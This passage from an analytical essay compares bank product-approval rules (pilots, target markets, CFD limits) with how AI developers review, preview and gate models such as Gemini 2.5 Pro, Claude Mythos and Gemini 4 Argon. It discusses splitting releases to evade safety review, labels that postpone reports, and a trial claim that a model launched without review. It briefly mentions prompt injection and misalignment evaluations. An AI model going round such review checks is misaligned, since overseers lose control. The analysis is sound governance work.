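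The developer could also release the changes one at a time, in the order the table lists them. The rate then goes from 6% to 10%, 18% and 32%. Suppose the rule requires a review whenever a release raises the rate by 20 points or more over the previous release. The steps are about 4, 8 and 15 points, so no release triggers a review. If staff instead compare each release with the last version they fully reviewed, the third is 27 points higher and triggers one. OpenAI's six-monthly check uses this better kind of baseline, since it covers changes in capability since the last update of the report, but it may come months after the third release.

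The stricter rule takes more time because staff have to test the whole product each time, and more updates will wait for a full review that finds nothing wrong. If that happens often, reviewers get used to approving and product teams start looking for ways around the process. A developer can reasonably set the limit higher to avoid this. Splitting up the score is a worse way to save time because it lets a product team avoid review by dividing its work into smaller releases.

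### Who does the sorting

The sponsor of a bank product usually knows first that it is changing, so the person who wants the launch tends to be the first to classify the change. The EBA's guidelines limit the sponsor's discretion by having the board set the definitions and letting the risk function demand a full review.

OpenAI does not name the person who decides whether a change to a model is material, but it does explain how the framework itself can be changed. Several senior staff and the Safety Advisory Group may propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI then publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see changes to the rules, which they normally can't with a bank's internal policy, but not how staff apply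 the rules to a particular update.

Companies can also use software for part of the sorting, as OpenAI already does with automated evaluations of new models. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. In some cases where OpenAI could not rule this out, it has treated the model as having crossed the threshold. That is a sensible way to handle doubt, and a bank could adopt a similar rule for borderline changes.

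Software that clears changes needs more supervision than software that only flags them, because reviewers discover within days that a harmless change was sent to them by mistake, but nobody looks at a dangerous change that was wrongly cleared. The company can estimate these misses by having people review a random sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software clears 900 changes in a year, and reviewers who check 90 of them find three that needed a full review. That suggests about 30 misses in all, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. Automated sorting also works only for risks that people know how to test. It would have little to measure for harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model in influence operations. OpenAI says its approach to this risk is at an early stage, and that monitoring after launch may suit it better than testing beforehand.

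Sorting can also fail because somebody gives a false answer about whether a launch needs a review. Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of this at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Molo contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accuses the company in the lawsuit of abandoning its charitable mission.

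Molo put his contention, which is not itself evidence, to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofit governance for Musk's side. Schizer's task was to say what the facts would mean if Molo proved them. He said that in that case a board could not accept the conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. This seems right, because skipping a review without consequences makes it easier to skip the next time.

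Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave recorded testimony. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. In the newspaper's account, her testimony concerns his dealings with executives in general and does not mention a particular safety review. It makes Molo's claim somewhat more plausible but does not establish it.

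Two former board members described a related problem. Natasha McCauley said in a video deposition that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what the chief executive told it. Shivon Zilis testified that the board had voiced extreme concern about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. Her complaint is also about the board not being told of the launch, and safety staff could have reviewed the product without the board knowing.

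The EBA requires a documented compliance opinion on new products and significant changes, so the committee can ask for the document if a sponsor claims that compliance has no objection. But a sponsor who says that a change is too small to count doesn't need to produce an opinion. A bank or a developer could close this gap by having compliance or safety staff also sign the decision that a launch needs no review.

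## Pilots, beta labels and research previews

A sponsor who cannot pass off a launch as a minor change can still call it a test, sometimes accurately. A bank may sell a new product to ten clients to find out whether its systems can handle it, and an AI developer may give a model to a few dozen organisations while staff work on its safeguards. Both firms limit the possible damage while they collect evidence. But a firm can also put "beta" or "research preview" on a product that anyone can use, and use the label to justify postponing part of the review.

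A company can change a product's label without changing the product. In July 2026 Google renamed the programme that gives business customers early AI features in its office software from Gemini Alpha to Gemini Beta. Google's *Gemini Alpha is now Gemini Beta* (2026) describes this as "solely a branding change", with the same prices, privacy terms and administrator controls as before. Software companies usually call a product "beta" once it has got further in testing than an "alpha", but Google announced no new testing with the change of name. A reviewer therefore has to ask what limits actually apply to a product labelled "beta".

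### How a bank limits a pilot

*6.1 General Requirements*, in the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), requires a bank's internal policies to define the requirements for a pilot or testing phase for new products. Before commercial launch, the bank must also assess a product's effect on its target market, and make changes if its scenario analysis shows bad results for those clients. The provision sets no maximum size or length for the pilot, so the bank has to choose both.

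The five-year note from the first section can also illustrate a pilot, again with invented numbers. The desk asks to try the note out first instead of asking for €200 million. The committee allows up to 20 sales, none larger than €500,000 and no more than €5 million in total, to named clients who have held shares before. The last day for sales is 30 June.

Each cap limits a different kind of growth. The cap on the number of notes exists because operations staff are booking them on a spreadsheet, and may manage 20 but not 300. The caps on size limit the loss if the hedge works badly. A miss of 8% of face value would cost the bank €400,000 on the pilot, against €16 million on the full €200 million. The client list keeps the note away from savers who may not understand it. The end date matters most when sales are slow, because a desk selling one note a month could otherwise carry on for 20 months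 before anybody reviewed the product again.

By the middle of April the desk has sold 13 notes worth €4.8 million, and a client asks for another €300,000. The desk could still make seven more sales, but this one would take the total to €5.1 million, over the €5 million cap, so the desk has to refuse. Ideally the trading system rejects the order, since a busy trader may forget the policy. The cap must also apply to face value. If the bank counted the notes net of hedges, as UBS did with its mortgage securities, the pilot could grow to almost any size without reaching the cap.

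The bank's next step determines whether this was really a pilot. In a well-run bank, sales stop and control staff write down what they found, such as how long each booking took and whether clients understood when they could lose money. The desk then submits the note for full approval. In a badly run bank, the sponsor emails to ask for a higher cap, arguing that the trial has gone well and clients are waiting. If each extension doubles the cap, five extensions raise it from €5 million to €160 million without any committee having considered a business of that size.

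American guidance offers some protection here, because the OCC counts a substantial change in scale as a modification if it alters the product's risk. A desk that wants to expand a pilot may still argue that there is nothing new to approve, since its first clients already own the product. A community bank made a similar argument, though not about a pilot, in an appeal summarised by the OCC. The bank was under an enforcement action, and supervisors had required written clearance for a prepaid debit card programme and refused it. The bank objected that it did not need clearance because it already offered similar cards and would just hire a vendor to help run this one. The supervisors' power came from the enforcement action, so an ordinary bank would usually have to settle the question with its own risk function.

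It helps if the rules separate temporary permission from ordinary approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prior Approval for Enterprise Products*, which applies to the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has one section on temporary approval of a new product and another on ordinary approval and public notice. A bank's policy can do the same, so that nobody mistakes a pilot file for an approval file.

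In the EU, a bank that sells the note to ten pilot clients is already marketing it, so the bank apparently must approve the note and define a target market before the first sale. A pilot lets the bank postpone deciding how much to sell, but the bank must still decide beforehand whether the note suits the buyers.

### What a small trial can find out

In the example, the bank would learn a lot from the pilot about booking errors but very little about a crash, because the index is unlikely to fall 40% between January and June. Although sales end on 30 June, the bank must hedge and value the notes it has sold for another five years.

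Small trials of AI models can similarly miss rare misuse. Suppose 2,000 people use a model for a month and none of them misuses it. If the share of misusers is p, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The developer can therefore be about 95% confident that the share is below 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that upper limit, 10 million users would include 15,000 misusers.

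That calculation is also generous, because it assumes that trial users resemble later users. Developers usually pick trial users they trust, who are the least likely to try to build a weapon. A trial that finds no problems is therefore good evidence about common faults but weak evidence about what the public will do.

### Previews that anyone could use

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and more than a million people signed up within five days. The company wanted feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses, a sensible purpose for a trial, but it did not restrict the trial to a chosen group. Developers could already pay to use closely related models, so the release changed who used the technology more than the technology itself. In the OCC's terms, ChatGPT resembled an expanded product more than a new one. Free users still saw the preview label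 in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI was already selling a monthly subscription.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows more clearly what such a label can postpone. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 with the label "experimental". The Decoder (2025) reported that by early April the company had opened a wider public preview with higher usage limits and a free tier. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that demand had risen by more than 80% that month on its two services for developers. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* that, despite the label, this was "a rather widespread release".

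Google had not yet published a model card, its name for a system card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to governments, and the newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three of the promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar pledges under a G7 code that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google was advertising the new model as ahead of its rivals "by meaningful margins", so it would have been hard to argue that the White House pledge did not cover it.

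Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The card appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who called any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". The spokesperson said a fuller report would follow when the final version became available to everyone.

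Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that people outside the development team tested the model with questions withheld from the developers, and that an internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed the results and made the release decisions. If this is right, the model did go through a launch review, but the evidence Google published was thin. The card gives scores for breaches of content policy, which for text were 3.6 percentage points lower than for an older model. It lists tests for dangerous capabilities among the work done, but gives no results for them and promises a separate report.

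Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations. Either Google had not finished its safety testing, or it had a new policy of holding back results until the model reached all users. Google's account fits the second better, and according to the card, the technical report comes after general availability. That would still be a poor policy, because people would use the model without the full report until Google dropped the word "preview", and Google alone decided when to do that. The full report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out in late June, about three months after the first release.

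In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a "breach of trust" in a letter published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against rapid AI development. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish its safety reports on a set timetable. Google answered that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The lawmakers' definition is better because users of a free preview are exposed to the same model whatever Google calls it.

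Other developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That label served a similar purpose to a beta or preview label, though it had nothing to do with testing.

### Previews for selected users

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the same word very differently in April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model could make large cyberattacks more likely that year. Amazon's cloud business called it a "gated research preview" in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude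 Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (AWS, 2026).

*Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the terms on which partners could use a model that Anthropic did not plan to make generally available. Partners were to use it for defensive work, such as finding weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. It promised to report publicly on the lessons within 90 days. It also wanted to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude model first, which is sensible because a safeguard that fails there does less harm.

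Eight weeks later Anthropic widened access from roughly 50 partners to about 200, after discussions with partners, the security industry and the US government. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access. The number of flaws is good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but weaker evidence that access was safe, which depends on whether anybody misused the model or let it leak.

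Anthropic wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to make such capabilities generally available. On 9 June it released its first model of this class to the public. The release is consistent with the earlier statement because the public version, Claude Fable, blocks or limits the model's work in risky areas, so the public did not receive the full cyber capability. But after only a week, an outsider would want to know which test changed the company's mind about the safeguards, or whether they were nearly ready all along.

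The restricted version has since become an established product. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor that vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, less than a third of the price planned for Mythos Preview. Between the two releases, US export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos 5, which it later restored to some American organisations with the government's approval. In October 2026 it moved the original partners into one of three permanent access tiers, which the next section covers under limits on use. All these expansions came before the pause in general releases of new advanced models that Scripps News reported at the end of November.

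Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon, but moved much faster. On 30 September 2026 it gave the model to selected cybersecurity partners through a programme called Fairwind. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vetted the organisations, restricted access to approved teams, and prohibited them from reselling or sharing the model. Google gave no date for a public release. Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that access would widen once Google was convinced the model was robust enough.

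Thirteen days later, Google was selling Argon to developers and businesses worldwide. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that free users were still excluded. In September Google had said that paying developers and subscribers to Ultra, its most expensive plan, would get access next, but by 13 October subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan could use the model too.

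Google had said that it would use early testers' feedback to improve the model's guardrails and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access. It promised a wider release "as soon as possible" in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. At the October launch, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google said it had evaluated the model for malicious use, misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and prompt injection (hidden instructions in a text that take control of a model). Google did report a review, but its promise of a release as soon as possible included no standard the model had to meet. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether the trial could have ended in a decision not to release the model.

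Thirteen days can be enough to fix faults that turn up every day, but the trial may have missed the faults that matter most to the public. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that Fairwind gives vetted defenders a version without cyber guardrails. If the September partners used that version, their work would have tested the model's capabilities but not how well the public version's guardrails resist attackers. Google would have needed separate red-teaming for that. CNA also describes Google as trying to regain ground on its rivals after months of delays, and that sort of pressure can shorten trials.

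### How EU law treats the label

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for a beta or a research preview. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. A free preview available in the EU therefore normally counts, and the developer's duties start with that release, even if the developer plans "general availability" for months later.

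The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that tests a model with its own staff can rely on this exemption, and a company that hires outside evaluators probably can too. It would be harder to rely on if partners pay for the model and use it in their daily work. The definition of reaching the market has no minimum number of users, so a release to 50 companies can count if some of them are in the EU. It is less certain whether a short, free trial with a few partners counts.

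The EU AI Act would not have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its duties for developers of general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025.

### A test for a real pilot

A reviewer can tell a pilot from a launch that is only labelled as one by checking, before the first user gets access, whether the firm has limited the number of users, set an end date, and planned how to withdraw the product, including from people who have come to depend on it. The reviewer can also check whether the product must pass a full review before the firm expands access.

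The scores below give two points for a clear limit or commitment, one point if it is partial, and none if it is missing. They are judgements based on what the two companies made public.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 0: free tier open to the public | 2: about 50 selected organisations, then about 200 |
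| End date | 0: none announced | 0: a deadline for a report, but none for the trial |
| Withdrawal plan | 1: Google could remove the model at any time | 1: Anthropic could end access at any time |
| Full review before expansion | 1: internal review before release, but the card came after the free tier | 1: security checks on new partners, but no new review of the model announced |
| Total | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

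Both companies get one point for withdrawal because they ran the models on servers that they controlled or could cut off. A company can have the right to withdraw a model without having a plan for doing so. Google had reserved the right to change preview models without notice, and in May 2025 it redirected requests for the March version to a newer one, angering developers who had built products on it.

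The score of two for Mythos Preview's user limit is slightly generous, since one partner can have thousands of employees. A bank's client list has the same problem if one client is a fund that resells the note. It is better to count the people or accounts that can reach the product, and to prohibit sharing, as Google did with Argon's first partners.

A product that scores zero on the first question should go to full review whatever its total, because a product open to everyone is not a pilot, however good its withdrawal plan. So should a product whose firm will not commit to a review before expanding. The missing end date is the easiest weakness to fix. Anthropic could have set a day in October on which every partner's access would lapse unless someone outside the product team signed a renewal. The sponsor would then have had to ask for more time, and the reviewers could have stopped the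 trial by not signing.

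## Setting limits on who may use the product, and for what

A pilot's caps end with the pilot, but a product that passes full review may stay on sale for years, so reviewers also have to decide who may use it and for what. In the EU, firms that make or sell investment products do this under MiFID II, a 2014 law on investment services that has applied since January 2018. AI developers have to make the same kind of decision about their models.

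### What the maker decides

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2016), which supplements MiFID II, sets out the detailed duties. A firm that designs a financial product must identify its target market "at a sufficiently granular level". It must also identify any group of clients for whom the product is wrong, which supervisors call the negative target market.

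The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national supervisors of investment firms, sets out five categories for doing this in its *Guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2023): the type of client, the client's knowledge and experience, ability to bear losses, risk tolerance, and objectives and needs. Under the guidelines, makers should fill in all five without merging any. The guidelines came into force on 3 October 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2023).

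For the illustrative five-year note, the desk might write that it is meant for private and professional clients who understand how a share index affects their repayment and that the bank could fail. These clients can do without the money for five years and could afford to lose all of it. They accept that risk in return for 6% a year, and they want income more than growth. The note is unsuitable for anyone who may need the money in two years or who wants a guarantee of repayment.

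ESMA works through the example of a similar product, a six-year note tied to three shares. Clients lose money only if one of the shares ends below half its starting price, but ESMA's target client must still be able to bear a total loss. ESMA concludes that firms should sell this note to private clients only through an adviser, who can check whether each client fits this description.

The maker also has to work out when clients would do badly. The Commission's examples are a worse market, financial trouble at the maker or another firm that the product depends on, too little demand, and far more demand than expected. If savers ordered €1 billion of the five-year note instead of €200 million, the bank's own hedging might move the market, and the staff booking notes on a spreadsheet would fall behind. ESMA expects the maker to use the results when it defines the target market, so a note that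 does very badly in a falling market should be offered to fewer people.

The maker also must not design a product that harms clients by letting it get rid of a risk it already holds. Without this rule, a bank in UBS's position in 2007 could have tried to repackage mortgage securities that professionals no longer wanted and sell them to savers. The maker is also barred from designing a product that earns it money only if its clients do badly.

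### What the distributor decides

The maker often doesn't meet the buyers, because another bank or an online broker sells the product. The maker therefore defines only a potential target market, based on theory and on experience with similar products. The distributor, the firm that sells to clients, uses what it knows about its own clients to turn this into an actual target market. The distributor must define a target market even if the maker has not.

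How much a distributor knows about a client depends on the service it provides. An adviser asks about savings, debts and plans. A broker that carries out orders after a short test can usually judge only the client's knowledge and experience, and for the simplest products it may not test even those. ESMA says such a broker should therefore consider more carefully which products it offers. It can leave a complex product out of its range, or keep it off the front page and show it only to clients who ask for it. ESMA also lists it as good practice for the broker's systems to block orders from clients outside the target market.

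Some sales outside the target market are legitimate. A cautious client with a large portfolio might buy a little of a risky product to spread risk, and the distributor need not report that sale to the maker if the product suits the portfolio as a whole. Sales to people in the negative target market should be rare, and the distributor should always report them to the maker and disclose them to the client. If such sales become common, the firm has probably drawn the target market wrongly or chosen the wrong way to sell.

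ESMA's advisory stakeholder group worried that very detailed target markets would favour large banks that sell their own products, because an independent broker could not match its client data to another firm's narrow categories. It also feared that cautious firms would offer riskier products only to wealthy clients. ESMA replied that supervisors had not seen this happen, and that firms were more likely to sell complex products too widely. This is only partly reassuring, because the reply rests on a review of how firms followed the rules, and such a review may miss clients whom a firm never served.

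### What supervisors found

That review took place in 2021, when supervisors from 26 countries examined 214 firms, 115 of them banks. ESMA (2022) reported that firms generally defined a target market and used the five categories. In some cases, though, defining the market was a "formalistic exercise", with too little detail and terms the firm had not made clear. "Investors with average experience" would be one such term, since two brokers could read it in opposite ways.

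Some firms also chose sales channels that did not fit their own target market. It was sometimes unclear whether the scenario analysis affected who could buy the product. Some firms did not review products often enough, and a significant number of distributors sent sales data to the maker only when asked.

Late reports from distributors can mislead a maker as well as delay it. Suppose a maker sells through ten distributors, and two of them each report, without being asked, that 3% of their sales went to clients outside the target market. The maker cannot assume 3% for the other eight, because the firms that volunteer their figures are probably the more careful ones. Under the 2023 guidelines, distributors should now send relevant information without waiting for a request.

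ESMA did not publish how many firms had each fault. National supervisors chose the firms by criteria such as market share and evidence from earlier investigations, so the sample does not show how common the faults were across the EU. The supervisors checked procedures, so their findings do not show whether clients of firms with better procedures lost less money.

Since 2016 the EBA has had separate guidelines for ordinary bank products, covering mortgages, personal loans, deposits, payment accounts, payment services and electronic money. They too require a target market, along with product testing, monitoring and suitable sales channels. France's banking federation challenged them in court, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that they had a legal basis.

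In 2019 and again in 2020, the EBA reviewed how firms applied these guidelines. It found good practice at some firms, but many did not focus enough on whether the product met consumers' needs. It judged the guidelines still fit for purpose and did not change them until 2026. The EBA was judging its own work, but its conclusion agrees with ESMA's review, which found that firms formally followed the rules but that their practice was mostly weak.

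The EBA's *amending Guidelines on product oversight and governance arrangements for retail banking products* (2026), published on 30 June, do not address that weakness. They mainly add duties for products with environmental or social features, to stop banks from marketing loans as greener than they are. They also extend the guidelines to consumer credit from non-bank lenders, depending on how each country has implemented the EU's consumer credit law. The changes apply from 11 January 2027.

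### When the regulator sets the limit

A firm that earns money on every sale has a reason to define the target market broadly. EU law lets regulators restrict or ban a product if clients do badly enough. The best-known case is the contract for difference, or CFD, which pays the client the change in the price of something the client does not own, such as a currency or a share. The client puts down a small part of the price, so small movements cause large gains and losses. *ESMA/FCA*, a note by the law firm CMS, reports that national supervisors found 74–89% of retail accounts typically lost money. Average losses per client ranged from €1,600 to €29,000.

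In 2018 ESMA restricted the sale of CFDs to retail clients and banned selling them binary options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing. According to the British regulator, the FCA, the new borrowing limits ranged from 30:1 to 2:1, depending on how volatile the underlying asset is. A client with €1,000 can take a position of up to €30,000 in the least volatile assets, where a 3.3% fall would wipe out the stake, and up to €2,000 in the most volatile, where it would take a 50% fall. Providers also had to give a standard risk warning and stop offering incentives to trade, and clients could no longer lose more than they had put in.

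ESMA could impose these measures for only three months at a time, so it renewed them until the end of July 2019 while national supervisors adopted permanent versions. The permanent rules still apply to new products. In its February 2026 statement *On identifying derivatives within the scope of the national product intervention measures*, ESMA (2026) warned that "perpetual futures" on assets such as Bitcoin were likely to fall under the CFD limits, and called their commercial name "irrelevant". In July it took a similar view of event contracts, which pay out on the answer to a yes-or-no question about the future. EU RegCORE's *Prediction Markets Under The Regulatory Spotlight* explains that the ban on binary options already covers event contracts that count as financial instruments.

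In the February statement, ESMA also says that a mass marketing campaign, or an email inviting every client to "get started now", is not consistent with a narrow target market. Anyone checking a firm's target market definition should therefore read its advertisements too.

Unlike a target market, a borrowing limit protects every retail client without anyone having to classify them correctly. But it restricts the few who understand the product as much as the many who don't, so such limits do not apply to professional clients.

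### The nearest equivalents at AI developers

AI developers use most of these tools in some form, though they rarely describe them in these terms.

| Rule for investment products | Nearest equivalent for an AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Target market | Vetted access | Most models have no defined group of users |
| Negative target market | Usage policy | Excludes purposes more than people |
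| Scenario analysis | Capability tests and red-teaming | Looks mainly at harm to outsiders |
| Borrowing limit | Refusals and filters | Users can try to get round them |
| Distributor's duties | Duties on companies that build on the model | Partly left to contracts |
| Sales reports | Monitoring of use | Shows requests, but often not who made them |

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as developing weapons or breaking into computers without the owner's permission. A bank can check a client's savings before the sale, whereas a developer usually learns a user's purpose only from what they type, and the user can lie. On its own, the policy mainly restrains honest people. It gives the developer grounds to close an account, but someone has to notice the misuse first.

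Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 comes closest to the way regulators treat CFDs. The two are the same model, with stricter safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted organisations. Similarly, retail clients face a cap on borrowing when they trade CFDs, while professional clients can trade without it.

A developer might want two versions of a model because a filter that stops most attackers can also block many harmless questions. In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million security questions a day, and one in a thousand comes from somebody planning an attack. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers' questions and wrongly stops 5% of the rest would block 900 harmful questions and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked questions would be harmful. Loosening the filter would help defenders but let more attackers through. With a separate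 version for defenders, the developer can keep the public filter strict, though a leak of the less restricted version would do more damage.

Vetting can also sort applicants by what they need. Security teams and life scientists can both apply for Mythos, but a hospital's security team doesn't need help with pathogens, nor does a virologist need attack code. Access tiers such as Anthropic's reduce risk most if each one lifts only the limits that would block its members' work.

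Many people reach a model through another company's product, which puts that company in roughly the distributor's position. Under the Commission's directive, the firm in direct contact with the client has final responsibility for meeting the product rules, while the maker must give it adequate information. Similarly, the EU's AI Act normally requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give the companies that build on it documentation of what the model can and cannot do. A company that then puts the system to a use the Act treats as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider itself, although most of the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. Under ESMA's similar reasoning, a firm that changes a financial product before selling it on will probably count as a maker too.

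The two chains differ in what the product's maker can see. The maker of a note gets totals from its distributors and never hears from the clients. An AI developer that runs the model on its own servers can examine the requests, but it may not know who sent them, because the company in between holds the customer's details. Neither firm in a chain has all the information unless they share data, and the weak reporting that ESMA found suggests that they won't share much unless a contract or a rule requires it.

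The AI Act's closest counterpart to a target market is "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents all count as evidence of it. This is a sensible safeguard for the same reason that ESMA warns about mass emails. A provider cannot easily write in its manual that a system is for drafting letters while its sales staff promote it for choosing whom to hire. For high-risk systems, the provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

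Regulators can also restrict AI models, as the US export controls on Mythos 5 showed. The AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the maker of a general-purpose model to limit its availability or take it off the market. ESMA restricted CFDs after supervisors counted the accounts that lost money, but a regulator that waits for comparable figures on the harm from a dangerous model may act too late.

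### Where the comparison breaks down

"Intended purpose" works for a system that screens job applicants, but it is hard to apply to a general model that also writes poems, translates contracts and finds software flaws. ESMA faced a small version of this problem with options, which are contracts that give the buyer a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The buyer of an option can lose only the price paid for it, but someone who sells one without owning the underlying shares can face unlimited losses. ESMA's example therefore sets a separate target market for each of six ways of using options.

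A general model has too many uses to list individually, so developers restrict a few dangerous ones and permit the rest. This in effect allows any harmful use they have not thought of. A bank, by contrast, has to say whom a product suits before selling it.

The developer also knows less about its users than almost any bank does about its customers. Someone who opens a free account with an email address is harder to classify than the client of an order-only broker, who at least has to prove who she is. Checking users' identities would help with repeat offenders and people barred by law, but it would reveal little about their intentions. Honest users would also lose some privacy, and those with good reasons to ask sensitive questions anonymously might stop asking.

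The most important difference is who bears the harm. Each of the five categories helps match a product to the person who could lose money on it. ESMA accepts that a CFD may suit clients who understand the risks and are prepared to lose money on average, because the money is theirs. But someone using an AI model can harm others. If an attacker uses one to encrypt a hospital's records, the hospital never accepted that risk, so the attacker's own risk tolerance does not justify the use.

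Some traits that make a client suitable for a bank product are a concern in a user of an AI model. Knowledge makes a CFD client safer, but it makes a hostile user of a hacking model more dangerous, because an expert can combine the model's partial answers into a working attack. Similarly, a high tolerance for risk helps qualify someone to buy a CFD but is a warning sign in someone who wants attack code.

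Product governance also takes some account of people outside the sale. Before launch, the maker must consider whether a product could threaten the stability of financial markets. The same question now applies to AI, and ESMA's *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) has a section on frontier AI and systemic cyber risks. The stability check is brief and comes last for a savings note, but it should come first for a model with strong hacking ability.

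### A target-market form for a model with strong hacking ability

ESMA's form can still be useful if the developer changes what it records. In this invented example, a developer wants to sell a model that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. ESMA lets makers add categories if the five are not enough, and the developer's form adds one.

| Category | Entry | How staff check it |
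|---|---|---|
| Client type | Organisations with their own security staff, and firms that test security for others; no private individuals | Company register; list of named users |
| Knowledge and experience | At least two people who have run authorised attack tests and can repair what the model finds | References and an interview |
| Ability to bear losses | Can restore a system that a test damages, and pay for harm to others | Recovery plan; insurance certificate |
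| Risk tolerance | Accepts interruptions only on systems it has agreed to test | Signed test plan |
| Objectives and needs | Finding and repairing flaws in systems it owns or has written permission to test | Proof of control over each system |
| Harm to outsiders (added) | Tells software makers about flaws that affect other users | Written disclosure policy |
| Negative target market | Resellers, traders in attack code, and anyone who cannot show permission | Ownership and business checks |
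| Sales channel | Directly from the developer | No access through partners that cannot apply the same checks |

A hospital group with six security staff easily qualifies for access. A dealer that buys software flaws and sells them to undisclosed customers falls into the negative target market, however skilled its staff are. A two-person testing firm is harder to classify because its work is legitimate and small clients depend on such firms, but it has little insurance and changes targets every week. The developer could place it in the grey area that ESMA describes between the positive and negative target markets. The firm would then get access for one client's systems at a time, after that client confirms that it has given permission.

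The developer can also borrow the idea of separate limits for separate uses. In ESMA's options example, clients first need an "advanced" account, and those who want to sell options must then pass another test and answer control questions from the firm. Similarly, every approved user could look for flaws, but only a few in each organisation could have the model write a working attack. Most defenders need to find and fix flaws, and many can do so without proving that the flaws can be exploited.

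The Commission's bad scenarios have close counterparts in an AI launch. The counterpart of a worsening market is a newly discovered, unpatched flaw in widely used software, and the counterpart of trouble at another firm is the theft of a customer's accounts. If the model sells badly, the sponsor will ask to admit resellers after all. If demand is much higher than expected, reviewers will fall behind. Four reviewers who clear five applications a day each can handle 20, so if 60 arrive every day, the queue grows by 400 in ten working days. The developer should decide before launch that applicants will wait, because once a queue has formed, the sales team will have a list of impatient customers.

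Even perfect vetting would not keep attackers out for long, because they can take over approved users' accounts. Suppose the developer approves 200 organisations with 30 named users each, and each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being taken over in a year. With 6,000 users, the chance of at least one takeover that year is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Limiting each organisation to five users lowers it only to about 63%. The developer therefore also has to limit what a stolen account can do.

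A block in the system, like those ESMA recommends to brokers, could stop the model from attacking any system that the customer has not registered. This would contain a thief who runs attacks through the developer's servers, but not one who has the model write attack code and then runs it elsewhere. Permission to produce working attacks should therefore be the most tightly limited. If only two users in each of the 200 organisations have it, the chance that somebody takes over one of their accounts in a year falls to about 33%.

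## Who can block a launch: veto, joint approval or escalation

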